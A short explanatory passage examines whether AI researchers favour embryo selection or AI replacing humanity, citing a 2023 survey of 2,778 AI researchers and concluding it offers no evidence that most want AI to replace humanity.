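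No representative survey seems to have asked AGI researchers whether they favour selecting embryos for intelligence or would welcome machines replacing humanity. The nearest evidence on replacement is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Its questions gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome of advanced AI, and about 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Many respondents don't work on AGI, and someone who hopes for a worthy successor to humanity might also want more safety research. Still, the survey provides no evidence that most AI researchers want AI to replace humanity.
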